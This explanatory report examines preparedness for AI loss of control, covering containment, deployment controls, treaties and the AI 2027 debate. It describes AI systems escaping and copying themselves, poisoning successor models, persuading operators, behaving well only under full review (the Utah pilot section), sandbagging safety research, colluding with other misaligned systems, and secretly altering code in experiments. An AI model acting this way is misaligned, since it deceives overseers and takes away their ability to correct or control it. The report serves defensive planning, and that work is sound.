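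*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), reports that governments have not settled what should trigger an emergency response and that there are gaps in the ability to detect and contain such an incident. If a year of today's progress took five weeks, as in the calculation with constant returns to research, a committee that deliberated for two weeks would miss almost five months of progress at today's pace. The rules for a halt would have to exist beforehand and depend on things people could still observe, such as unexplained network traffic or electricity use that doesn't match the declared computing jobs.

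A power to halt research is open to abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow down every company except one it favours. Companies that feared this could resist the necessary legislation until it was too late. Requiring an independent body to confirm a halt within days would reduce the danger without delaying the first response.

### What if a system is already outside?

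Once copies of an AI system are running on other people's computers, switching off one building won't stop them all. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds that researchers have written much about preventing a loss of control but very little about how to respond to one. His framework combines an immediate response, to contain the system and neutralise the threat, with long-term work to help infrastructure and institutions survive a loss of control.

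A government might have to identify an escaped AI system before it could contain it. In a RAND exercise, *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it. An attack by an escaped system could look like an attack by another country, and mistaking one for the other could start a conflict while the system kept spreading.

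The most detailed look at last resorts is Vermeer's (2025) *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He considers only measures with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. He assumes an extreme scenario in which the system has spread or soon will spread around the world, threatens humanity and can survive without human maintenance.

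One option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 detonations, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Even then, the pulse might not destroy the right machines. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to about a tenth, and many data centres may offer similar protection.

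| Option | What it would take | Main cost or danger | Vermeer's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | About 150 nuclear detonations for a tenth of the world's land | Widespread loss of power, and possible nuclear retaliation by countries that mistake it for a first strike | Possibly not viable |
| Stopping internet routing | Control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of them probably outside the United States | Loss of services that depend on the internet | Perhaps feasible for a time, but a capable system might find other routes |
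| Shutting down the internet's address directory | Control of 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States | Same | Easier, but a capable system might not need the directory |
| Disconnecting cables and exchange points | Work at hundreds of sites around the world | Same | Would slow traffic but not stop it |
| AI programs that hunt the system or use up its computing power | Programs able to break into the same computers and compete with it | They might also escape control | More promising than the others, but highly speculative |

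Disrupting the internet would at best keep an AI system from spreading or coordinating its copies. People would still have to remove every copy, and organise that work without the internet. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and the main undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites, private cables and connections within countries would remain.

AI programs designed to hunt an escaped system could run on whole data centres, which would give them an advantage because the escaped system might have to gather computing power from many scattered machines while hiding. But a hunting program under tight human control might be too restricted to win, and removing the restrictions could create a second rogue system.

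Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, and that prevention and planning with other countries matter more. He leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, but thinks they would probably be better wherever people know which sites to target.

Local measures would also be more useful before AI systems become self-sufficient, because people could in principle withdraw the labour and electricity that an escaped system needed. In practice, the owners of rented or hacked servers might keep copies running without knowing it. The system's dependence on people therefore helps only if someone can find the copies. Regular inventories of large computing sites, with named contacts who could disconnect them, would cost far less than anything in Vermeer's table.

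### Useful work has to leave the building

A perfectly isolated system would be useless, because its owner wants answers, designs and code, and each of these gives the system some influence over the outside world. If an isolated system designs a vaccine and a new chip, and people build both without being able to check every detail, the system has acted outside its data centre even though its weights never left.

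AI systems that do AI research have an especially direct way around containment, because their main product is the next AI system. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could "poison" the development of its successors. If the company then sold the successor to the public, the sale would carry the original system's influence outside the company.

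Operators can limit how much information an AI system outputs. A system that only picks one of ten human-written designs conveys at most about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), while a long report conveys hundreds of thousands. A smaller output leaves less room for manipulation or hidden flaws, but it also makes the system less useful. Even a single bit can do great harm if it answers a question such as whether to launch a missile.

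The people who run the system are another weak point because they would read its output every day, and AI systems already persuade better than expert humans in written conversation. Someone convinced that the system was being mistreated, or that it could cure a relative's illness, might need little more persuasion to connect a cable. Requiring several people to approve any new connection would help, especially if some of them never talked to the system.

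Commercial pressure may weaken containment more than persuasion. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 66% per quarter at first. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance before competition drives the price down. At that rate, if a company isolated a new system for six months, the price of the system's abilities would fall by 88% before the company sold anything. Its managers would have a strong reason to decide after only a month that the system was safe enough.

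Governments could feel a similar pressure if they believed an isolated system would give them a military advantage. The rules would be easier to keep if the people who could relax them didn't profit from doing so.

### How soon would others have the same capabilities?

Even perfect containment at one company does not contain a competitor's system. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the hardware on which someone could train or run a dangerous system is therefore currently elsewhere. These companies' share could rise a lot within a few years, and containment at a few companies would then cover more of the world's AI hardware.

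Training a leading model also takes less hardware than many people had assumed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. NVIDIA's H100, a chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. About 32,000 of them could therefore do 10²⁶ operations in 90 days:

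10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 32,000

Many large technology companies and governments could afford that. They would still need the right algorithms and data, and much more computing power for the experiments before a final training run. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), so others would probably need more chips to get the same result.

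The disclosure matters for any plan that finds dangerous projects by monitoring large clusters of chips. A pseudonymous forum user, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), argues that it is bad news for international agreements that rely on such monitoring. One proposal would let developers publish their algorithms, assuming that authorities could monitor every cluster big enough to use them. If smaller clusters are enough, publishing the algorithms could help projects that nobody monitors. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the largest ones may have used more chips.

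Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold at which regulation applies to large developers' models from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. Training a model at the lower threshold would take only about 3,200 H100s running for 90 days. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by IT之家, says rules should consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run. A limit on pretraining loss wouldn't fully replace one on compute. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so a limit on loss alone would miss improvements from that stage.

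Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough idea of how quickly capabilities spread. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long these models took to match the best proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a wider gap of six to seven months in computer security.

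These comparisons use only models that companies have released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, the last of which scored well above the company's best public model. If a company keeps its strongest model private for one to three months, open-weight models would match it about four to ten months after it was built. At today's pace, containment at the leading companies could keep a new capability from everyone else for roughly that long, although other companies with closed models could catch up sooner.

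A software intelligence explosion could widen the gap between the leading company and its followers. Suppose the leader suddenly starts making progress three times as fast as today, when a follower is six months behind. The table shows how much later the follower would reach the same capabilities.

| When the leader reaches the capability | Delay if the follower stays at today's pace | Delay if the follower speeds up just as much after reaching the leader's starting point |
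|---|---|---|
| At the start of the explosion | 6 months | 6 months |
| Six months later | 18 months | 6 months |
| A year later | 30 months | 6 months |

Followers with fewer chips would probably fall between the two columns. For capabilities close to today's, however, the explosion doesn't provide extra time. If the leading system could already carry out devastating cyberattacks at the start, others could do the same about six months later. Containment could last longer for more advanced abilities, such as designing machines that nobody yet knows how to build.

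Falling costs would then put a capability within reach of more people. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a project that needed $1 million of computing would cost about $77,000 a year later and less than $6,000 after two years. These figures cover running a model, not training one. Commenters on their article say that companies may be selling at a loss, and that the cost of finished, checked work probably falls more slowly. But an attacker doesn't always need reliable work and may be able to afford many failed attempts.

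Theft of a model's weights would remove most of this delay, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. To contain capabilities for longer than a few months, governments would have to extend the rules to the leaders' competitors, including those in other countries. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing tools to verify such agreements, because companies and countries that doubt each other's compliance will be tempted to race. They also note that the spread of capabilities makes it harder for any single company or state to dominate the others. A successful agreement would therefore leave very few companies or states in control of the most powerful systems, and other countries might refuse to join unless they had some say over how those systems were used.

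## Which controls on deployment would still work?

Containing an AI system does little good if its owner then connects it to a laboratory, or if a competitor builds a similar system without containing it. Deployment controls are rules or mechanisms that limit how AI systems can affect the physical world, by restricting what people may use them for and which actuators they may operate. For example, if a robotic laboratory accepts work only from licensed customers, an escaped AI system can't use it just by paying.

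Some of these controls depend on understanding the AI. A regulator who approves a system because it passed safety tests is predicting how it will behave later. After people lose oversight, they can no longer tell whether a system passed because it is safe or because it recognised the test.

Other controls only limit what a system can affect. A pump with a mechanical limit on its flow can't exceed that limit, whatever commands it receives. Luuk favours such controls, which he borrows from computer security: giving each program only the permissions it needs, dividing sensitive tasks between several people, and requiring a hardware key for dangerous commands. He also wants designers of purely digital systems to "put physics in the loop", so that important actions can't run at the speed of software.

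Many controls don't require people to understand the AI system but still depend on their judgment. For example, an official who approves an AI system's order for a toxic chemical has to judge whether the stated purpose is plausible. A superhuman system could probably invent a very plausible one.

| Control | Who would enforce it | What evasion would look like | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for automated laboratories and factories | Health, safety and industry regulators | Unlicensed sites, or one project divided among several licensed ones | Slower research, especially at small laboratories |
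| Checks on orders for hazardous materials | Suppliers, under government rules | Front companies and many small orders | Delays for legitimate buyers |
| Human authorisation for weapons and grid operations | Armed forces, grid operators and their regulators | Deceiving the person who approves, or bypassing the switch | Slower responses in an emergency |
| Limits on remote updates | Product regulators | Changing the AI on a server instead of the software in the robot | Slower security fixes |
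| Control of precision gears | Governments of the countries that make them | Stockpiles, salvaged gears and simpler robots | Fewer and more expensive robots |
| Caps on robot numbers | National licensing bodies, and foreign inspectors under a treaty | Hidden factories, or machines that don't legally count as robots | Lost production |

### Laboratories and hazardous materials

A licence for an automated laboratory could require its operator to record every instruction, identify the AI system that sent it and keep a way to stop the machines by hand. The US government already makes laboratories register before they work with the most dangerous pathogens. But that requirement depends on which organisms a laboratory has, so one that lets an AI system design experiments with ordinary materials may not need to register.

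How long a licence takes to grant depends mostly on what people have to approve. In the Ginkgo experiment, GPT-5 designed 29,527 mixtures. Approving each one would have taken a person about 490 hours at a minute per mixture, and the person would probably have stopped reading them by the ten-thousandth. Approving a list of permitted ingredients might take an afternoon, so reviewer fatigue would be less of a problem, and the machines could then reject any mixture containing an ingredient that wasn't on the list. The list would have delayed some useful work, since GPT-5 also suggested new ingredients, and it wouldn't catch a dangerous combination of permitted ones.

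Buyers can get around checks on hazardous orders by using a fake company and splitting the purchase into smaller orders, as the US Government Accountability Office showed in 2016. Its investigators set up three fake companies and applied for licences to buy radioactive material. Officials rejected two of the companies but licensed the third. Suppliers then agreed to sell the investigators quantities that together reached a more dangerous category than any single order.

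An AI system with money could run many such companies at once, each with a convincing website and a helpful person on the phone. A shared register of orders would help, because suppliers could see the total ordered. Visits to the buyer's premises would also help. They are slow and expensive, but they don't depend on documents that an AI system could have written.

### Remote updates and precision gears

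On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes. A malicious update could change the behaviour of millions of robots just as quickly. If owners had to install each update by hand, it would spread more slowly, and the number of robots in use would matter less.

Pressing a switch on each of 3 million robots, at a minute per robot, would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working for a year. That is a small expense for a fleet that might cost $300 billion. Delayed fixes for dangerous flaws would be a bigger drawback of requiring the switch. A regulator could let manufacturers turn off a faulty function remotely but require someone on site before a robot gains a new one. Attackers might then use the remote shutoff to stop robots that people depend on, but this would usually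 be less dangerous than hijacking them.

The rule would also have to cover the computers that control the robots. In Binder's central estimate, one server controls about 30 robots, so changing the AI model on that server would change how all 30 behave without any update to the robots themselves. Mechanical limits on a robot's speed and strength would still apply whichever model the server ran.

Controlling the supply of precision gears could limit the number of robots. Denain and Rivière find that other gears besides planetary reducers are scarce. At current output, a second type would also limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, and a third to about 1 million. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure the force and position of a joint, would limit it to about 1.25 million. Established Japanese suppliers now face Chinese competitors who accept lower profits and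 work close to the robot makers, so an effective control would need at least Japan and China to take part.

This control would weaken as suppliers expanded their output, because inspectors would have to find every new gear factory. Robot makers could also respond to the shortage by designing robots that use fewer gears. Denain and Rivière mention the company Physical Intelligence, whose robots do high-precision tasks with simple grippers. These grippers need far fewer gears than a humanlike hand.

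A shortage of gears would hardly affect drones. Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could make 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 after a jump in demand. Controlling gears could delay AI self-sufficiency but would do little to prevent an attack with armed drones.

### Who has to approve a launch?

The United States requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone handles a nuclear weapon, and many of its warheads have locks that prevent them from arming without a code. Neither measure requires understanding AI. Both prevent unauthorised use, but they would not stop a leader who gave a valid order because of false information.

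In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. His judgement was useful because he had a reason for doubt that didn't come from the warning system. If an AI system supplies the warning, the analysis and the recommended response, the person who approves the launch has no independent reason to doubt them and adds little protection.

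With conventional weapons, requiring human approval can mean losing the fight. The Phalanx gun, which protects ships from incoming missiles, can fire without approval because the crew may have only seconds. US military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't require someone to approve every shot. Armed forces facing large numbers of fast autonomous drones would have a strong reason to require approval for fewer and fewer shots. Armed forces also enforce these rules on themselves, and outsiders can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software requires approval.

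Some actions on a power grid also happen too fast for anyone to approve. When a line fails, protective equipment disconnects it in a fraction of a second. People could approve slower and more consequential actions, such as changing the settings of that equipment or installing new control software.

An attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 shows how a physical control can fail. The plant had safety controllers designed to shut it down before an accident. Each controller had a key switch that blocked reprogramming unless someone turned it to the programming position. Staff had left the switches in that position, so the attackers could load their own code over the network. A mistake in that code caused a shutdown, which led to the attackers being discovered. An inspector could have found the problem by looking at the switches, and switches that turned themselves back after an hour would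 have prevented it.

Luuk's simulated agents had to wait for every approval, whereas a real system could try to mislead or wear down the person approving its actions. Control-room operators who accept hundreds of good recommendations per shift will probably accept a bad one too. Approval is likely to work better if people only have to give it for a few rare actions that can do lasting damage, and if they can check an instrument that the AI system doesn't control.

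### Utah's acne prescriptions

Regulators often want to check a new system closely at first and relax the checks if it does well. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a small example of this approach. Adults in Utah can get acne treatments from an AI system made by the company Nolla Health, without visiting a doctor. The one-year pilot has three stages:

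1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards each day.
3. From then on, a physician reviews a sample of the prescriptions each week.

This is reasonable for an ordinary product. If 100 prescriptions contained no serious error, the true error rate would probably be below 3%, because a 3% rate would have only about a 5% chance of producing none. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, the limit falls to about 0.6%.

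The reasoning depends on the system behaving the same way after the checks loosen. The first stage measures the rate of harmful prescriptions while a physician approves every one. A system that could tell which stage it was in, and had some reason to cause harm, could keep that rate at zero and then write as many harmful prescriptions as it liked once physicians only checked samples. A longer first stage wouldn't help, because 10,000 good prescriptions would measure the first rate more precisely without giving any information about the later one. The stage wouldn't be hard to recognise, since the schedule is public and the system might notice that physicians had stopped correcting it.

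The weekly samples offer some protection. If physicians check a random share s of prescriptions and the system issues k harmful ones, the chance that they miss all of them is:

(1 − s)^k

If reviewers check a random 5% of prescriptions, they would miss a single harmful one 95% of the time. If there were ten harmful prescriptions, they would miss all of them 60% of the time, and if there were fifty, only 8% of the time. Random checks are therefore good at finding repeated problems that reviewers can recognise, but they would usually miss a single harmful act, and they come too late to prevent it. That is tolerable for a badly chosen skin cream, but if a laboratory made a dangerous virus even once, the disaster would already have happened.

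There is no sign that Nolla's system would behave like this, and it couldn't do much damage if it did. It can choose only from treatments that people approved in advance, and it doesn't offer pills or treat severe acne. These limits apply in all three stages and protect patients even if everyone is wrong about the AI. A regulator who applied the same approach to a laboratory or a power grid could relax the reviews as evidence accumulated, but would have to keep the system's permissions narrow enough that one unnoticed failure was survivable.

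Utah's experience also shows that the checks depend heavily on who decides when to loosen them. An earlier pilot let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, the state's medical licensing board urged the Office of AI Policy in April 2026 to suspend that pilot, and the office declined. The consumer group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review under such schemes becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

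But Utah moved cautiously. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* shows that a practitioner was still authorising every request about five months after the launch. Testers who tried to mislead the system had found weaknesses in it.

### Could the United States and China agree on a pace?

A country that adopted all these controls alone would bear the burden while its competitors kept the benefits. The most detailed proposal for sharing that burden is Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China agree on limits that delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

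*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the text, explains how the agreement would work. The two governments would first take control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that each side's inspectors could visit. Both countries would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, and stop in the mid-2030s when AI systems matched the best human experts. People would use those systems, kept under heavy guard, to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

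The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The second estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, then after about four years 1.5% of the chips could do as much as all of them could at the start. Plan A would also have companies publish their algorithms, to remove a reason to race. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, supports publication only if governments can suppress secret projects, and expresses growing doubt that they can.

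Plan A also contains the most specific proposal for limiting robots. AI-run industry would have to stay inside monitored economic zones, and production of robots and chips could grow no more than fourfold a year. The United States would be allowed 80 million robots in 2032, and a permit for each would cost about $200,000.

This cap is very loose compared with other estimates. Fourfold annual growth means doubling every six months. If manufacturers made 3 million humanoids in 2030 and then expanded at the fastest wartime rate for US fighter planes, 2.8-fold a year, the world would have made only about 35 million by the end of 2032. The cap would matter only if robots were already building robots much faster than that. To delay AI self-sufficiency, a government would need a far lower cap and would give up far more production.

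The permit price gives an idea of what the cap would cost. Buyers would pay $200,000 on top of the price of the robot, so the most valuable robots blocked by the cap would each have been worth about $200,000 more than they cost to make. If a robot could do $240,000 of work a year, as Davidson and Hadshar estimate, the permit would pay for itself in ten months. Owners would save $200,000 on each unlicensed robot, which gives them a strong incentive to cheat.

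Negotiators would also have to define a robot. Manufacturers made 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, but most were vacuum cleaners, which nobody wants to count. Self-driving lorries and automated machine tools are harder to classify. According to the review, the cap would probably be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many each country already had. The review suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement for a year or two to avoid delaying it.

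Critics question the supporters' hope that the plan could work without trust. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that each country would still have to trust the other's declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. He adds that by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist yet. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan would make computing visible to both governments but doesn't settle how they would decide what to do with that information. This gap is serious because someone would have to decide when it was safe to raise the limit, which depends on understanding the AI.

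Inspection itself may be achievable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing special hardware and building a data centre that both sides trusted. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years.

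The agreement might not last, either. The last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. Plan A is meant to finish within about a decade partly for this reason. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%, and the risk of catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does.

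### What governments have actually promised

Governments have so far promised much less. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

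In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a broader agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. G20 declarations are normally political commitments that no court can enforce, so the compact would probably bind companies only if countries put it into their own laws.

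| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Legally binding? | Could an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China "joint guardrails" | Declared, without details | No | No, because there is nothing specific to check |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Declared by one side | No | Hardly, because software decides whether a weapon waits for approval |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed | No | Partly, if it includes independent checks |
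| Plan A | Proposed by a research group | No | Chips and large factories probably, once the monitoring equipment exists |
| Utah's acne pilot | In force | Yes, under an agreement with the state | Yes, by the state and reviewing physicians |

Declarations can still be useful. An officer who refuses to connect an AI system to a weapon can cite one, and diplomats can use one as the starting point for a treaty. But a government can't plan its defences around a promise it can't check. "Human control" is especially hard to verify because a country can comply on paper by having a person approve everything the AI recommends.

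Governments could make the promise easier to check by tying it to physical things. Inspectors can count robots leaving a factory, see whether a laboratory's machines have a manual stop, and check the position of a key. They are unlikely to get the same access to nuclear command systems, because the owners have good reasons to keep the details secret. A more modest step is already under way between the United States and China. After an earlier summit in September, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to contact each other about AI incidents (Axios, 2026), and either government can test it by calling.

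## Who would build the defences if the strongest AI systems cannot be trusted?

Someone has to design, make and install air filters, software fixes and inspection equipment. After a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would probably do most of the design work and might direct the installation too. If the most capable systems were misaligned, people would be relying on the same systems they needed protection from.

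Daniel Kokotajlo and several AI researchers discussed this problem on the forum LessWrong in July 2025, in reply to Vitalik Buterin's essay on the scenario *AI 2027*. They argued about an ending in which people have more than two years to prepare for an attack but spend that time helping the attacker.

### How the delay passes in *AI 2027*

The two endings of *AI 2027* depend on one decision in October 2027. OpenBrain, a fictional US company, has automated its research with an AI system called Agent-4. About 300,000 copies run at 50 times human speed, and algorithms improve as much each week as they normally would in a year. Safety researchers suspect that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But their evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In the ending that Buterin criticises, a committee of company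 and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

In AI 2027, the researchers who distrust Agent-4 turn out to be right. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 earns trust by giving excellent advice. AI 2027 says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a realistic chance of keeping control.

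In 2028 Agent-5 convinces US military leaders that China is developing terrifying new weapons, while the leading Chinese system makes the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones without the usual regulations. Human workers there build factories by following instructions Agent-5 sends to their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month. The two AI systems then arrange a peace deal in which a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces them. It serves the two systems instead of the two countries, and it attacks in mid-2030.

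About two and a half years therefore pass between the loss of control and the attack. Building the robots takes time, consistent with the argument from physical delay, but people do much of the building themselves, and they trust the system more with each week that passes without a betrayal.

The scenario's robot production of a million a month, or 12 million a year, is above the range that Denain and Rivière call plausible even three years after a jump in demand. Kokotajlo said the writers did not expect events to move quite as quickly as in their story. But a slower build-up wouldn't help much if people still trusted the system, because they would have no reason to spend the extra years on defences.

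### Could the second-best AI build them?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin's argument relies on the second-strongest AI installing defences as fast as the strongest builds factories. He thinks defence is unrealistic only if one developer gets very far ahead of everyone else. He opposes concentrating AI development in a single project, even a well-meaning one, because nobody could resist its system if it turned out to be misaligned.

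Kokotajlo doubts that a friendly rival would still exist by then. He expects the leading companies to buy, join or crush their competitors during 2028, so that nearly all new technology comes from systems working towards the same misaligned goals. Governments could also concentrate AI in one company. In the scenario, the White House has a plan to seize other companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

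He would be more optimistic if several US companies stayed within three months of the leader throughout the explosion. So far, the competition looks more like that than like the scenario. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) noted that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and described a future in which two rivals are one month behind. In December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best proprietary one.

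A short lag can still mean a large gap in ability. If the leader makes a normal year's progress every week, a competitor two months behind is almost nine years of progress behind, and one six months behind is 26 years behind. Kokotajlo fears that the stronger system would think of an attack the defenders had missed, or find a way to sabotage their defences.

Davidson replies that a six-month lag matters little if a takeover has to wait years for physical infrastructure. This is probably right about construction. If a robot army took three years to build, defenders who started six months late would still have two and a half years, and installing air filters wouldn't require the newest ideas. The lag matters much more for hacking and persuasion, which the leading system could use to disable the defences or to stop people from funding them. Davidson's argument works only if people are suspicious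 enough to start building defences and the rival's system can protect them during construction.

Kokotajlo also argued that defences that prevent a quick defeat may not be enough to win a war. Even if France had an unhackable power grid, it would still face an army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, suggested that the US military might buy AI from several companies so that no single system controlled all its forces. Kokotajlo thinks the United States could do this but wouldn't, because it would slow the race with China and officials would already have decided that OpenBrain's systems were safe.

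### Would rival systems stay rivals?

Having several developers doesn't help if all their systems are misaligned. Finnveden thinks several misaligned superintelligences would probably work together to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, doubts that even hundreds of companies would provide much protection, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

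Having several companies helps less if they use similar methods. Suppose each of three companies has a 50% chance of producing an aligned system. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). If they all use the same method and it either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the chance is only 50%. Kokotajlo adds that careful companies might fall behind. He expects the extra work of making a system safe to delay a company by more than three months, and he thinks a rival that far behind could not help.

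Davidson asked why misaligned systems would side with one another instead of with people. A single system that preferred to deal with people could expose the rest. People can back their promises with courts and contracts, whereas a system that plans to break the law and deceive its owners gives its allies little reason to trust it. A system that wanted only a modest amount of money or computing power might be satisfied with what people could legally give it.

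Others doubted that people could make such a deal work. Thane Ruthenis, a commenter on LessWrong, argued that people couldn't enforce an agreement with a superintelligence or check that it was keeping its side, and that if they asked it for checking tools, it would supply ones with flaws they couldn't find. Finnveden favours offering deals, but thinks that even if offering a large share of all future resources would prevent a takeover, it is less than 50% likely that people would offer enough. A few individuals could hand over a lot of money, but they would find it hard to grant legal rights that a later government couldn't take away.

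People would also need to know which system was telling the truth. Finnveden expects that beyond some level of AI capability, people could no longer judge one system's accusations against another. Davidson thinks some evidence might still be simple enough for people to check, such as records of a system trying to copy its own weights out of the company. A deal is therefore more likely to work if people make it early, while they can still check accusations, and if the system that comes forward can point to concrete evidence.

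### Deliberately poor work

Demski also objects that AI systems would be producing all the defensive technology. If an invention threatened their plans, they could fail to produce it or produce a bad version. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does most of its work well, because people would otherwise notice and train it to do better. It sandbags only on the small part of safety research that might expose it or solve the problem, and on research that would lead to its replacement by a system it doesn't want.

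Current models have sabotaged work in experiments. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulated high-stakes situations in which leading models secretly changed code, or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The researchers were looking for failures, so their cases are evidence that models can behave this way, but not of how often they do in ordinary work.

To detect missing ideas, Davidson proposed that a company ask its AI system for the 50 most promising defensive technologies and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the system had left out, the company would have some evidence of misalignment. It could then train the system to stop holding back, and hope that the training would carry over to other tasks. Davidson doubted that a company would make this much effort, and was unsure how much it would help.

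Kokotajlo replied by comparing AI systems to OpenAI. If outside experts listed the ten best ways to stop AI companies from gaining too much power, OpenAI might not be doing any of them. Yet few people would treat this as proof of bad intentions, because experts disagree about priorities and OpenAI could always point to something related that it is doing. An AI system could likewise run many impressive defensive projects but leave out the ones that would stop it.

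Finnveden thought the comparison understated the power of a company's staff over their AI. He saw them as more like the US government and the rest of society together putting pressure on OpenAI than like a few campaigners criticising it. Kokotajlo agreed that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the system and wanted the defences. He had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a few worried junior employees. So Davidson's test could work in a company that distrusted its AI, but would probably achieve little in one whose leaders had already decided to trust it.

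Training against sandbagging might also teach a system to hide it better. In the scenario, OpenBrain responds to the warning signs with quick retraining. The signs go away, and the leaders conclude that they have reduced the risk.

Sandbagging is less of a problem for defences that people already understand. A misaligned system could withhold a new vaccine, but people know how to build air filters and can test them by counting the particles that get through. The system could still persuade people to spend their money on something else.

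### Three ways to check the work

People could check an AI system's work with a weaker model that they trust, with machine-checked proofs, or with independent experts.

| Check | What it could catch | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker trusted model | Clumsy sabotage, suspicious code and some lies | Work it doesn't understand |
| Machine-checked proof | Software that breaks a precisely stated rule | Whether the rule is the right one, or whether a filter or vaccine works |
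| Independent human experts | Missing ideas that people can think of, and equipment that fails a test | Ideas beyond human experts, and faults designed not to show up in tests |

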